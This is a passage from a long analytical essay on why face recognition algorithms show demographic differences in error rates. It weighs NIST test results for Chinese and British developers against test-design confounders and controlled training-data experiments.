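The contrast is by far the largest for China and smaller for its neighbors. This is roughly what one would expect if Yitu had trained mostly on Chinese faces and the features it learned also helped, though less, with similar faces. The choice of baseline hardly matters, since the figure for China is 30 with either Russia or Ukraine in place of Poland.

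The Ghana figure is a rough placebo test, because the supposed cause should be absent for Ghanaians. A Chinese company has no obvious reason to have many photographs of Ghanaians, yet the gap between Ghanaian and Polish men is about three times smaller with Yitu's algorithm. Either the training set included more African faces than expected, or the algorithm is generally better in a way that narrows gaps for many groups. Grother and colleagues expect more accurate algorithms to have smaller differences between groups, which fits the second possibility.

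General quality probably does not explain all of the Chinese result. Across the 15 tested countries outside East Asia and Eastern Europe, the median contrast is also about 3. Dividing 33 by this leaves a factor of about 12 specific to China. Perhaps general improvements shrink large gaps more than small ones, in which case simple division overstates this factor. On a log scale, the gap between Ghana and Poland is 60% as large with Yitu's algorithm as with Imperial's. If the gap between China and Poland had shrunk in the same proportion, Yitu's algorithm would still wrongly match Chinese men about eight times as often as Polish men, but the two rates are about equal.

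South Asia fits the explanation less well. The contrast for India is close to the one for Japan and larger than the one for the Philippines. Yitu's false match rates for Pakistani and Chinese men are both about the same as its rate for Polish men. The contrast for Pakistan is only 4.6 because Imperial's algorithm has a much smaller gap between its Pakistani and Polish rates. But if a rate near the target were a sign that a developer had trained on local faces, Yitu's results would suggest that it trained on Pakistani faces as well as Chinese ones.

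### Why two algorithms prove little

Random error in the individual rates is too small to produce a 33-fold contrast. The rate for Somali men is based on 1.7 million comparisons, which would include about 50 false matches at the target rate. That is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30%, or somewhat less precisely because the same photographs appear in many pairs.

For a claim about developers, however, the number of developers matters more than the number of comparisons, and here each country has only one. If location had no bearing on the ratio, the Chinese algorithm in a randomly chosen pair would still have the lower ratio half the time. This pair was also not random, since Grother and colleagues presented Yitu's grid as an example of a Chinese algorithm with reduced rates. Deepglint's algorithm had the common pattern of high rates across East Asia, so replacing Yitu with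 Deepglint in the calculation would probably give a much smaller contrast.

The calculation also assumes that the two algorithms would have had the same ratio between Chinese and Polish men if both developers had trained them on the same faces. This is doubtful because the ratio varies widely even among algorithms from Chinese developers. Some of the contrast between the London and Shanghai algorithms may therefore be ordinary variation between companies.

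Imperial's algorithm may not represent software trained on European faces. Biometric Update's *New facial recognition dataset and optimization method announced by iQIYI* (2019) reports that iQIYI, a Chinese video company, partnered with Imperial College London at a computer vision conference that year. Imperial researchers also worked with Tsinghua University and a Chinese startup on WebFace260M, a very large public face dataset, according to Biometric Update's *Big jump in public face biometric dataset size*. We can't tell from these collaborations what data was used to train the algorithm that NIST tested, but they show that a developer's location in London is weak evidence of which faces are in its training set.

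The Polish baseline also has a weakness. NIST set each algorithm's threshold using American police photographs. The captions of its scatter plots describe the people photographed as White men, although another caption refers to randomly paired photographs. If the captions about White men are right, this procedure pulls every algorithm's false match rate for Europeans toward the target, however well the algorithm separates them. An algorithm that separated Europeans badly would get a higher threshold, which would also lower its false match rate for Chinese men. The 33-fold contrast could then come partly from weak features for European faces. Too few Europeans in the training set might cause that too, but it would be a worse outcome than better features for Chinese faces, because the higher threshold would produce more false non-matches. Grother and colleagues count Yitu's algorithm among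 the most accurate, so weak European features are unlikely to be the main explanation.

NIST published a grid for each of the 126 verification algorithms, so a researcher could calculate the ratio for one algorithm from every developer and compare whole countries. That would largely solve the small-sample problem, but it would still not show what data the developers had trained on.

### Can the exceptions be explained by unseen data?

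Training data could still explain the pattern if Deepglint, the clearest exception among the Chinese developers, trained mainly on Western faces. This is possible because companies in China can download the same face datasets as companies in the United States. *Munich Security Conference*, a study of where face datasets come from and who uses them, reports that Chinese surveillance companies including SenseTime, Hikvision and Megvii used datasets created by American companies and universities for research.

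But the use of American datasets does not predict which Chinese developers had high rates on East Asian faces. Hikvision and Megvii had low rates, while SenseTime's algorithm had high ones. The companies may have added different amounts of their own data, or used the American datasets only for research and not in the software they sent to NIST, but nobody can check this from the test results.

The reply also risks making the explanation untestable. If low error rates from a Chinese developer count as evidence of many Chinese faces in its training set, and high rates count as evidence of few, then no error rate could count against the explanation. Deepglint would be a real test only if someone learned the makeup of its training set independently of its error rates. A mostly Chinese set would be evidence against the explanation, while a mostly Western set would be evidence for it and against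 using the developer's country as a proxy for its training data.

The South Asian results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Lookman and TigerIT may have missed the target on South Asian faces because they had few local photographs, or because local photographs are not enough to reach it. Yitu's algorithm came close to the target for Indian and Pakistani men even though Yitu is not based in South Asia, so something other than a developer's location must be able to lower these rates.

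### What is known about Yitu's training data

Grother and colleagues give a training data figure for only one developer, Yitu. At a meeting in London in October 2017, the company reported that its training data included on the order of a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. It said the photographs showed fewer than that many people but did not give a number, and NIST did not know whether these photographs were the whole training set.

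This statement is the best direct evidence for the data explanation, since the algorithm with the most striking result on Chinese faces was apparently trained on an enormous number of them. But the company made the statement about two years before NIST published its study, and may have changed the training data before submitting the algorithm.

Biometric Update's *Yitu Technologies’ AI powers massive facial recognition capabilities* reports that Yitu's Dragonfly Eye platform had logged 1.8 billion photographs in a government database of Chinese nationals and visitors to the country. This number is easy to confuse with the first, but it refers to photographs that the system searches, and a company can search a database without training on it.

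Yitu's reported billion Chinese photographs would make its training set both more Chinese and much larger than most. According to Biometric Update's article on WebFace260M, Google used 200 million images of 8 million people for *FaceNet*, and Facebook used 500 million faces of 10 million people. A billion photographs is five times Google's figure and more than 700 times the 1.3 million that Linghu and colleagues used.

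The share of Chinese faces and their number are therefore different explanations. Suppose a developer trains on a billion photographs of Chinese people and 100 million of everyone else. The set is 91% Chinese, but it still has more photographs of other people than most academic collections have in total. The resulting algorithm could do well on Chinese faces and reasonably well on many others, which resembles Yitu's results. If the number matters most, other developers could lower their false match rates by adding Chinese faces and keeping everything else, but if the share matters most, doing so might make the algorithm worse for another group. We can't tell from NIST's results which matters most, because nobody knows either quantity for the other developers.

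The number of people photographed, which is missing, also matters. A billion photographs could be 50 each of 20 million people or two each of 500 million. The first set would show each face in many conditions, while the second would train the network to tell far more people apart. Two companies whose training sets have the same share of Chinese faces could therefore train their networks quite differently.

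Yitu attributed its success to more than data. After the company won a category of a 2017 competition, its research scientist Shuang Wu told Biometric Update's *Yitu Tech ranks first in ID accuracy at Face Recognition Prize Challenge* that solving real-world problems took a state-of-the-art algorithm, powerful computing infrastructure and a large enough dataset, and that engineering also played a significant role. Yitu was promoting itself, but an outsider would want to hold several of these factors constant.

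### Other differences between developers

Cavazos and colleagues list image quality, the makeup of the image population and the algorithm's architecture as possible sources of differences in accuracy between races. Developers differ in these and other ways. But the calculation above removes anything that changes all false match rates by the same factor, so a rival explanation for the Chinese result has to involve something that helps with Chinese faces in particular. Faster computers alone are therefore unlikely to explain it.

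The type of training photograph is a better candidate for the cause. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), in an annex on matched groups, describes the test images as high-quality frontal portraits with white backgrounds, taken in immigration offices. If Yitu's Chinese photographs were mostly identity portraits, its network was trained to tell Chinese people apart in almost the same kind of picture. Another developer might have trained on just as many Chinese faces in web snapshots and done worse on this test. The accuracy of the identity labels could differ too. Developers who collect faces from the web have to remove photographs filed under the wrong name. If they do this less reliably for Chinese names, the network is trained on less accurate labels for Chinese faces, however many there are.

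Developers usually train several versions of a network and keep the one that performs best on a validation set, a collection of labeled images not used for training. A company that validates on Chinese faces will tend to keep the version that tells Chinese faces apart well, even if all the versions learned from the same photographs. Choosing among similar versions is unlikely to produce a 33-fold contrast by itself, but over years of development, the preference for networks that do well on Chinese faces can also influence the choice of architecture, loss function and new data.

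Customers reinforce that preference. Biometric Update reports that more than 20 provincial security departments and more than 150 municipal security systems in China used Dragonfly Eye. If such a system compared a photograph with 1.8 billion stored ones at a false match rate of 0.001, about what Imperial's algorithm had for Chinese men, one search would produce 1.8 million false matches. Even at NIST's target rate, it would produce 54,000. A company with these customers has to reduce false matches among Chinese people by every available means, not only by collecting more Chinese faces but also by setting stricter thresholds.

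Developers who mainly cared about their rank in NIST's tests had less reason to reduce differences between demographic groups. Grother and colleagues write that a prime incentive for participants was to reduce false non-matches across the whole test population. Since 2017, NIST had also been giving developers of verification algorithms their results by demographic group, hoping that they would fix the differences. Some may have done so and others not, which would be another difference between developers unrelated to the faces available in their country.

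The training objective is another plausible explanation. Grother and colleagues suggest that developers without more diverse data might change their cost functions, or objectives, to reduce differences between groups. They cite a proposal that one developer made in November 2018, and they cite the same reference for their statement that Idemia had publicly described how it achieved its even false positive rates in database searches. Idemia's results make it unsafe to infer the makeup of a training set from even error rates alone, though they do not show that a new objective would have produced Yitu's results on Chinese men.

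Finally, developers chose whether to take part and what to submit. Many of the algorithms were prototypes that may not have been for sale. A Chinese company might submit the version it sells at home or one built for export, and the two could have been trained on different faces. The Chinese developers in the test also included large suppliers to the police, so comparing countries partly means comparing kinds of business.

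A company is unlikely to have done well by learning the test images themselves, which largely rules out one possible confounder. In its related tests of database searches, NIST withheld its government photographs from developers, so they could not train or tune their software on them. Participants in those tests did, however, receive technical feedback between rounds.

Most of the remaining rival explanations involve local faces somewhere, whether in the validation set, the customers' databases or the training photographs. The tests therefore give fairly good support to the broad claim that companies which work extensively with Chinese faces can build software that tells them apart well. They give weaker support to the narrower claim that the proportions of different groups in the training set cause the pattern.

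### Evidence that would identify the cause

The most direct remedy would be for developers to disclose, for each algorithm, how many people of each origin were in the training set, how many photographs of each person they used and what kind, along with the same facts about the validation set. Researchers could then compare developers within a single country. If Chinese developers with more Chinese people in their training sets had consistently lower ratios of East Asian to European false match rates, differences between China and the West could not explain that pattern. Size, customers and objectives could still vary along with the data, so disclosure would narrow the possible explanations without proving the cause.

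Companies rarely disclose this much, but one partial disclosure came through a regulator. Everalbum, now called Paravision, ran a photo storage app called Ever and developed face recognition software. According to the Harvard JOLT Digest, the US Federal Trade Commission described in its complaint how the company combined users' photographs with public datasets to make four training sets over several years. That description does not include the racial makeup of the sets.

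The same case offers a chance to compare one developer's algorithms before and after a change in training data. In *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service*, Paravision announced that it would delete all of Ever's photos and videos and would not use them to train its models. A spokesperson later said that the service closed in August 2020 and that the model released that September used no Ever users' data, according to a news article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The company's settlement with the FTC also required it to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photographs. NIST's 2019 study included algorithms from the company, so there are results from before the change.

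Comparing the old and new versions would not isolate the effect of training data, because the 2020 model was a new generation and may also have had a new architecture or objective. Other developers were improving at the same time. Biometric Update reported in 2022 that demographic differences had decreased as developers worked on them. Another difference in differences could remove this shared trend. Suppose the company's ratio between East Asian and Eastern European false match rates fell from 20 to 10, while the typical ratio among other developers fell from 20 to 12. The company's ratio fell by a factor of 2 and the others' by a factor of about 1.7, which leaves a factor of only 1.2 for the change in data and anything else specific to the company.

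The result would also be hard to interpret without knowing how the old and new photographs differed. If both collections had the same mixture of faces, an unchanged ratio would not count against the data explanation. Better evidence would come from a developer that added a known number of East Asian faces to its training data, left its code alone and submitted both versions of its algorithm to NIST.

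NIST could have arranged something close to this by inviting developers to retrain their algorithms on its own images, but Grother and colleagues did not do so. If several companies had trained their existing networks on one shared set of photographs, with the same validation set, any remaining differences between countries would have had to come from something other than those photographs.

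## How much of a group difference comes from the test images and the way errors are counted?

The same algorithm can show a large gap between two groups, a small gap or a reversed one, depending on which photographs the testers use, which pairs of different people they compare and where they set the match threshold. Part of a measured difference may therefore come from the test rather than from anything the network learned. If the test accounted for the whole developer origin effect, there would be no reason to attribute any of it to training data.

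### Choosing the impostor pairs

A tester who pairs strangers at random gets many easy comparisons, such as a young Polish man with an elderly Kenyan woman. Random pairing can also create a gap between groups when the algorithm has the same error rate within each. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of strangers within group A and within group B, and never confuses a member of A with a member of B. If the test collection is 80% A and 20% B, people from A have a false match rate of 0.0008 and people from B have one of 0.0002, a fourfold gap that comes entirely from the makeup of the collection.

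Grother and colleagues measured how the pairing of impostors affects the Imperial College London algorithm's false match rate. They kept the portraits and the threshold fixed and restricted which impostors could be paired. The table gives false matches per million comparisons for four countries, averaged over both sexes and all ages, so the figures differ from the earlier ones for men aged 35 to 50.

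| Born in | Any stranger | Same country | Same country, sex and age group | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3.0 | 23 | 87 | 29-fold |
| Russia | 5.0 | 20 | 62 | 12-fold |
| Vietnam | 160 | 1,300 | 4,700 | 30-fold |
| Somalia | 250 | 8,100 | 20,000 | 83-fold |

Russia and Somalia are the extremes among the 24 countries, so full matching raised the rate at least twelvefold in every country. Choosing an impostor from the same country raised the rate almost eightfold for Poland and Vietnam, and matching sex and age as well raised it almost fourfold again.

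The effect on the gaps between countries is less regular. The rate for Vietnamese faces is about 52 times the rate for Polish faces with random pairing and about 54 times with full matching. But the ratio between Somalia and Russia grows from about 50 to about 330, so a tester who reported only random pairs would understate that gap by a factor of nearly seven.

Grother and colleagues think that testers adopted random pairing from fingerprint recognition, where genes have no clear influence on the fine arrangement of the ridges. But people of the same sex, age and ancestry tend to have more similar faces.

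The country grids that revealed the developer origin effect avoid the problem of an unbalanced collection because they hold country, sex and age group fixed, but they don't remove every difference in pairing. Two people from the same country may be more closely matched if most of its population shares an ancestry than if it has many ethnic groups, which could make India's impostor pairs easier to tell apart than Korea's.

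The group with the higher false match rate can depend on the ages of the people tested. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame, cites a test by Howard and colleagues of one commercial algorithm. African Americans had the higher false match rate among men under 40, and Caucasians had the higher rate among men 40 or older. Two laboratories could therefore test this algorithm on volunteers of different ages and reach opposite conclusions about which group has the higher rate.

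### Which strangers set the threshold

Pairing also affects the false non-match rate when testers set the threshold to give a chosen false match rate. O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues (2011) studied this in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, using a fusion of three of the best algorithms from the 2006 competition, two Western and one East Asian. They compared 1,088 photographs with another 1,088, which gave 3,306 same-person pairs and 1,180,438 impostor pairs. They ran this comparison once with moderately difficult photographs and once with difficult photographs of the same people.

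At a false match rate of 0.001, the fused algorithm accepted 79% of the moderately difficult same-person pairs when impostors were unrestricted and 69% when they were limited to people of the same sex and race. For the difficult photographs, acceptance fell from 15% to 8%. The algorithm and the same-person pairs were the same in both tests. Impostors who resemble each other have higher scores, so keeping the false match rate at 0.001 requires a higher threshold, which rejects more same-person pairs. A second collection of photographs, from Sandia National Laboratories, gave similar results.

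In another experiment, O'Toole and colleagues took the same-person pairs from one race and the impostor pairs from another. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that the algorithm accepted, again at a false match rate of 0.001.

| Impostor pairs that set the threshold | Caucasian, moderately difficult | Asian, moderately difficult | Caucasian, difficult | Asian, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
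| Caucasian | 66% | 85% | 8% | 16% |
| Asian | 49% | 70% | 3% | 6% |

With a separate threshold for each race, Asian faces do slightly better than Caucasian faces on the moderately difficult photographs, 70% against 66%. With one threshold for both races, the Asian advantage is about 20 percentage points, whichever impostors are used to set it. On the difficult photographs, Caucasian faces do better with separate thresholds (8% against 6%), but Asian faces do better with either common threshold.

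O'Toole and colleagues were surprised that recognition of Asian faces was more accurate with Caucasian impostor pairs than with Asian ones. Asian impostor pairs had higher similarity scores, so replacing them with Caucasian pairs lowers the threshold needed for a given false match rate. With a common threshold for both groups, the false match rate would be higher for Asian faces.

The researchers also mixed the impostors gradually, adding 1,000 pairs at a time. Acceptance of Caucasian same-person pairs fell steadily as Asian impostor pairs joined the Caucasian ones. In the opposite simulation, acceptance of Asian same-person pairs rose as Caucasian impostor pairs joined the Asian ones, varying by up to 12 percentage points over the whole range. Such mixtures change in practice, and O'Toole and colleagues give the example of an airport where flights from the Far East land in the morning and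 flights from Europe land in the afternoon. A journal version of the study, by Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2012), added impostors chosen to resemble the target face, which also affected measured performance.

### Four algorithms on easy and hard photographs

Cavazos and colleagues tested four algorithms on East Asian and Caucasian faces to see how much the measured gap depends on the test. Their photographs came from a University of Notre Dame collection with three levels of difficulty (the Good, the Bad and the Ugly). They used only indoor pictures, with between 380 and 389 people at each level. The volunteers had stated their own race, and their age range was narrow. Both groups were photographed under the same conditions, so differences in photography are unlikely to explain any gap.

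The oldest algorithm, A2011, combines three algorithms from the 2006 competition. The others are deep neural networks, and the researchers chose the newest two partly because their training data is well documented. The training set sizes below come from slides by Cavazos and colleagues. The last two columns give the area under the accuracy curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect performance.

| Algorithm | Training photographs | AUC, Caucasian | AUC, East Asian |
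|---|---|---|---|
| A2011 | Unknown | 0.9816 | 0.9770 |
| A2015 | 982,803 | 0.9903 | 0.9738 |
| A2017b | 5,714,444 | 0.9997 | 0.9992 |
| A2019 | 993,153 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 |

By AUC, which averages over all thresholds, the two newest networks had almost no gap, and A2019 was very slightly better on East Asian faces. At false match rates below 0.001, however, both networks did better on Caucasian faces, a difference that an average can hide. Cavazos and colleagues add that a difference at such low rates may depend on only a few pairs.

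The gap also grew as the photographs got harder. On the Good and Bad photographs, A2017b and A2019 were about equally accurate for the two groups, while A2015 and A2011 were more accurate for Caucasian faces at a false match rate of 0.0001. On the Ugly photographs, every algorithm except A2011 was more accurate for Caucasian faces. That exception may be an artifact, because A2011 combines the top three algorithms of the 2006 competition, and the photographs were sorted by difficulty using scores from those same three algorithms.

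O'Toole and colleagues apparently also used the A2011 fusion. On the moderately difficult photographs, called Bad here, they found it marginally better on Asian faces, whereas Cavazos and colleagues found it better on Caucasian faces. O'Toole's earlier test included outdoor photographs and used a false match rate of 0.001 instead of 0.0001. Either difference might have reversed the result.

Regardless of these choices, all four algorithms needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces than for Caucasian faces to reach the same false match rate, so any common threshold would produce more false matches among East Asians. Two possible explanations are that the networks all learned from too few East Asian faces, or that the East Asian volunteers at this university resembled each other more than the Caucasian volunteers did. Cavazos and colleagues give the number of training photographs but not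 their racial makeup, and the networks also differ in architecture, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Exposure and skin tone

Bad photographs mostly cause false non-matches, because blur or poor lighting makes two pictures of one person look less alike. Grother and colleagues found that the ranking of groups by false non-match rate changed with the type of photograph. In police mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest rates and Black people the lowest. In border-crossing photographs, which often don't meet the photographic standard, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates.

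Grother and colleagues attribute the change to image quality. The standard for mugshots grew out of late-1990s work that explicitly considered how to photograph both dark and light skin. A hurried picture at a border counter can leave a dark face underexposed, with large areas where the software finds no usable features. But the two collections differ in more than image quality. They show different people, one labels race and the other country of birth, and differences in the time between photographs could also explain the order in the mugshots.

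The camera can affect the results as much as the face does. Cook and colleagues (2019), whose work Cavazos and colleagues review, had eleven commercial systems photograph 363 volunteers. Of the characteristics they examined, skin reflectance had the largest effect. Darker skin was associated with longer acquisition times and lower similarity between two pictures of the same person. According to Grother and colleagues, the devices produced markedly different pictures of the same people.

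Photo quality is a poor explanation for the false match rates in the cross-country test. NIST describes those portraits as close to the passport standard and expects them to be free of problems such as blur. In a separate test of four algorithms, Krishnapriya and colleagues found that using only photographs that met the passport standard improved accuracy for both African Americans and Caucasians but explained only some of the difference between them.

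In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Krishnapriya and colleagues then tested whether dark skin itself causes false matches. They used only mugshots of African American men, which let skin tone vary while excluding many other differences between racial groups. They used scores from two networks to select two sets of impostor pairs, which are pairs of images of different men. One set scored just above the threshold that gives one false match in 10,000 comparisons, and the other scored in the middle of the distribution, where the software would never confuse the two men. If dark skin caused false matches, the first set should have contained darker faces.

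Three people rated each photograph on a six-step scale from light to dark, and at least two of them agreed on 93% to 96% of the images. The distribution of skin tones was nearly the same in both sets of pairs. A second experiment corrected the colors using the standard gray background of the mugshots and added six human raters and an automated measurement. The correction greatly changed the ratings of individual images. For 150 photographs of one man, most automated ratings were in the three lightest categories before correction and in categories three to five afterward. The two sets of pairs still had similar skin tones after the correction.

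This is good evidence against the simple claim that darker skin means more false matches. It is weaker evidence about the gap between African Americans and Caucasians, because hardly any of the men had skin in the two lightest categories. The experiments also covered only false matches, so they do not contradict Cook and colleagues, who found lower scores for pairs of images of the same person.

### Hair, head coverings and visible face

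The clearest example of a gap that comes from the test images is the one between women and men. Women often have higher rates of both errors, and an obvious possible cause is training data with too few women. In an experiment described in the same review, Albiero and colleagues kept the same network and changed the photographs.

The researchers first used software to mark which part of each image showed the face, excluding hair and neck. In mugshots, the face filled 25% to 45% of the image for most women and 45% to 70% for most men, largely because women's hairstyles more often covered the ears and the sides of the face. In a collection of Asian celebrities, the ranges were 20% to 55% for women and 55% to 80% for men. The researchers then masked the outer region that rarely showed a woman's face and paired each photograph of a woman with the photograph of a man whose visible face area overlapped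 most with hers.

With equal areas of face visible, the false non-match rate for African American and Caucasian women was the same as the men's or slightly lower, and the gap for Asian women narrowed. This happened even though the network had been trained on a collection with many more men than women, so unequal training data was not needed to explain the original gap in false non-matches. The gap in false matches remained, because pairs of different women still had higher similarity scores than pairs of different men.

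A scarf or hat can hide part of the face, as hair does, but this doesn't explain the high false match rates of Somali men, who almost never wore head coverings. The review also found no effect of face size or shape on the gap between men and women. In one test, matching 464 photographs of each sex by the ratio of face width to height did not visibly change the score distributions.

Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, examined 47 attributes in 3.3 million photographs with two networks. They used control groups to judge whether an unbalanced test set could have produced each difference. Accessories, hairstyles, hair colors and face shapes had strong effects on recognition. Hairstyle varies with sex and ethnicity, so part of an apparent difference between demographic groups can come from hair.

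### What a fixed test set cannot do

Every algorithm in the cross-country test compared the same portraits, which limits how much the portraits can explain. Suppose that the comparisons for group $g$ have a certain difficulty $d_g$, and that this alone separates the groups. The false match rate of algorithm $a$ is then

$$F_{a,g} = h_a(d_g),$$

where $h_a$ is a function that rises with difficulty. A better algorithm may have a lower and flatter $h_a$, so its gaps may be smaller. But if Chinese pairs are harder than Nigerian pairs, every algorithm must have more false matches among the Chinese.

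Among men aged 35 to 50, Imperial's algorithm had about twice as many false matches for Chinese pairs as for Nigerian pairs, while Yitu's had about a quarter as many for Chinese pairs as for Nigerian pairs. These opposite results can't both be explained by one group's images being harder for every algorithm. The threshold is probably not the cause either, because Grother and colleagues write that the trends in these grids are very similar at any threshold.

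Reversals in accuracy are less informative than reversals in false match rates. Krishnapriya and colleagues tested four algorithms on the same images, and two recognized African Americans more accurately while the other two recognized Caucasians more accurately. But all four needed a higher threshold for African Americans to reach a given false match rate. All four algorithms in the study by Cavazos and colleagues similarly needed a higher threshold for East Asians. When every algorithm errs in the same direction, the test images remain a possible cause.

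One counting rule could produce a false reversal. If an algorithm cannot extract features from a photograph, Grother and colleagues give every comparison with that photograph a score of zero, which lowers the false match rate. An algorithm that often failed on Chinese faces would therefore appear to produce few false matches among Chinese people. But if failures were independent, it would have to fail on 29% of the Chinese photographs to halve the false match rate, and on about 83% to lower it 33-fold. Failures at that rate would also cause it to reject most genuine Chinese travelers, which is hard to reconcile with Yitu's place among the most accurate developers.

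The test images can still contribute to a reversal if they are difficult in more than one way. For example, hair might cover the forehead in many portraits of group 1, while many portraits of group 2 have glare on the skin. An algorithm trained on many covered foreheads but little glare would do worse on group 2, and one with the opposite training would do worse on group 1. Retaking the portraits with bare foreheads and even lighting could remove both gaps, so the images would be part of the cause. But the two algorithms would also have to handle hair and glare differently, and that difference could come from their architectures or objectives as well as their training photographs.

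## What happens when only the training data is changed?

Researchers can train their own networks on different mixtures of faces while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. These experiments test whether a larger share of one population in the training photographs makes a network better at telling members of that population apart. Outsiders can't run this test on Yitu's algorithm by retraining it on European faces and resubmitting it to NIST.

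This question predates deep learning. *Face recognition algorithms as models of the other-race effect* (Furl, Phillips and O'Toole, 2002) used algorithms to examine how early contact with faces could produce the effect in humans. Simulations of this kind showed that a neural network reproduces the other-race effect if it learns its features from faces of a single race. The unequal experience has to come while the network is learning those features, so there is no reason to expect a system to get better at recognizing Chinese faces merely by searching a database full of them.

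Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, tested six algorithms on photographs grouped by sex, age and race (Black, White or Hispanic). Three were commercial products, two involved no training, and one was trainable. According to *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues, 2022), training on one group alone raised accuracy on that group and lowered it on the others.

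### From a mostly White training set to a balanced one

In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) trained the same deep 34-layer network with the same ArcFace loss on two collections of celebrity photographs. The first, CASIA-WebFace, has about 500,000 photographs of 10,000 people, and about 85% of the photographs show Caucasians and under 3% show Asians. The second, Equalizedface, which the researchers built for comparison, has 590,000 photographs of 14,000 people, 3,500 from each of four groups. They also trained separate networks, each on 7,000 people from a single group.

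For each group, the test used 6,000 pairs of photographs that the researchers had picked because they were difficult. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each network judged correctly.

| Training set | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 92.2 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| Equalizedface | 93.9 | 93.0 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| 7,000 people from the tested group only | 93.7 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

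The network made twice as many errors on Asian pairs as on Caucasian pairs when trained on CASIA-WebFace, and about one and a half times as many when trained on Equalizedface.

Equalizedface differs from CASIA-WebFace in more than its racial mixture. It has 40% more people and 18% more photographs, and its labels may be cleaner. Accuracy on Caucasian faces rose even though the new set has far fewer photographs of Caucasians, so some of the improvement on Asian faces is probably general. Errors fell by a factor of 1.7 on Asian pairs and 1.3 on Caucasian pairs, which leaves a factor of only about 1.3 specific to Asian faces.

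The last row of the table shows how much training on one group's photographs helps a network recognize the others. A network trained only on 7,000 Asians was less than one percentage point better on Asian faces than one trained on 3,500 Asians and 10,500 other people. For Indian faces, the mixed training set was clearly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that faces of all groups share low-level features, so that photographs of one group also help with the others.

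They also conclude from the remaining gap that some races are inherently harder to recognize. The experiment does not establish this, because the test pairs could be harder for some groups. In their survey *Demographic Bias in Biometrics*, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020) report that the studies they reviewed did not attribute differences to any race being inherently harder to recognize.

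### Eighty-nine mixtures of four groups

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tested whether an equal mixture is the best one. They trained on BUPT-BalancedFace and tested on pairs from Racial Faces in-the-Wild. They first trained networks on 7,000 people from one group, using four methods five times each. These are the average accuracies with ArcFace, in percent.

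| Trained on | Tested on African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

Each network did best on the group it had trained on. The network trained on Caucasians was 12.7 points better on Caucasian faces than on Asian ones, while the network trained on Asians was 3.1 points better on Asian faces. Changing only the training photographs reversed the gap, as it did with the other three methods.

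In absolute terms, though, the network trained on Asian faces was worse on Asian faces than the one trained on Caucasian faces. In the NIST result, by contrast, Yitu's false match rate for Chinese men was far below Imperial's. If the network result held generally, it would count against the explanation that Yitu did well because it trained on Chinese photographs.

The poor result of training on Asian faces probably does not hold generally. Wang and colleagues also trained on 7,000 Asians and tested on this benchmark, and their network reached 91.3%, almost 20 points more than that of Gwilliam and colleagues. The difference between the two studies is about 15 points for Indian faces, but only about 5 for African and Caucasian faces. Gwilliam and colleagues found that many faces in the Asian and Indian training photographs, but not in the African and Caucasian ones, fill more of the picture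 than those in the test set. Wang's team used five landmarks on each face to crop the pictures, which should remove most differences in size. The poor result is therefore more likely to come from how Gwilliam's training photographs were framed than from anything about Asian faces.

In the main experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues trained on 89 mixtures, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. They measured bias as the variance of the four accuracies. The table shows some of the ArcFace results.

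| Training mixture | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, rest equal | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| All African | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| All Caucasian | 66.5 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 40.9 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

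Gwilliam and colleagues stress the comparison between the first two rows, where using slightly more African faces lowered the variance without lowering average accuracy. This is weak evidence because they give only one result per mixture, and a one-point change in Caucasian accuracy is enough to move the variance from 13.5 to about 10.8. Of the 22 mixtures closest to equal, 21 had a lower variance than the equal one, including a mixture with extra Caucasian faces. It is hard to see why extra Caucasian faces would reduce a Caucasian advantage, so the equal mixture's higher variance may be due to chance.

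The larger differences are safer to rely on. Training only on African faces gave a higher average and a lower variance than the equal mixture, and training only on Caucasian faces gave about three times the equal mixture's variance.

The mixture in the last row had the lowest variance, but it is not a good example for developers to follow because its accuracy was lower than the equal mixture's for every group. The variance was low mainly because accuracy on Caucasian faces fell by almost nine points.

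### The same photographs, shown more often

These experiments measure accuracy on difficult pairs, a score that combines false matches and false non-matches. NIST's cross-country test instead counted false matches at one threshold. Bruveris, Gietema and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of measure as NIST in *Reducing Geographic Performance Differentials for Face Recognition*. They worked at Onfido, a British company that checks identities by comparing a customer's selfie with the photograph on an identity document.

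They took a 100-layer network trained on a public set of celebrities and trained it further on 6.8 million pairs of selfies and documents. About 61% of the pairs came from Europe, 4.7% from Asia and 0.5% from Africa. At an overall false match rate of 0.00001, the further training cut the false non-match rate from over 20% to 0.6%. It also widened the differences in false match rates between continents, leaving the rate for two Africans at 63 times the rate for two Europeans.

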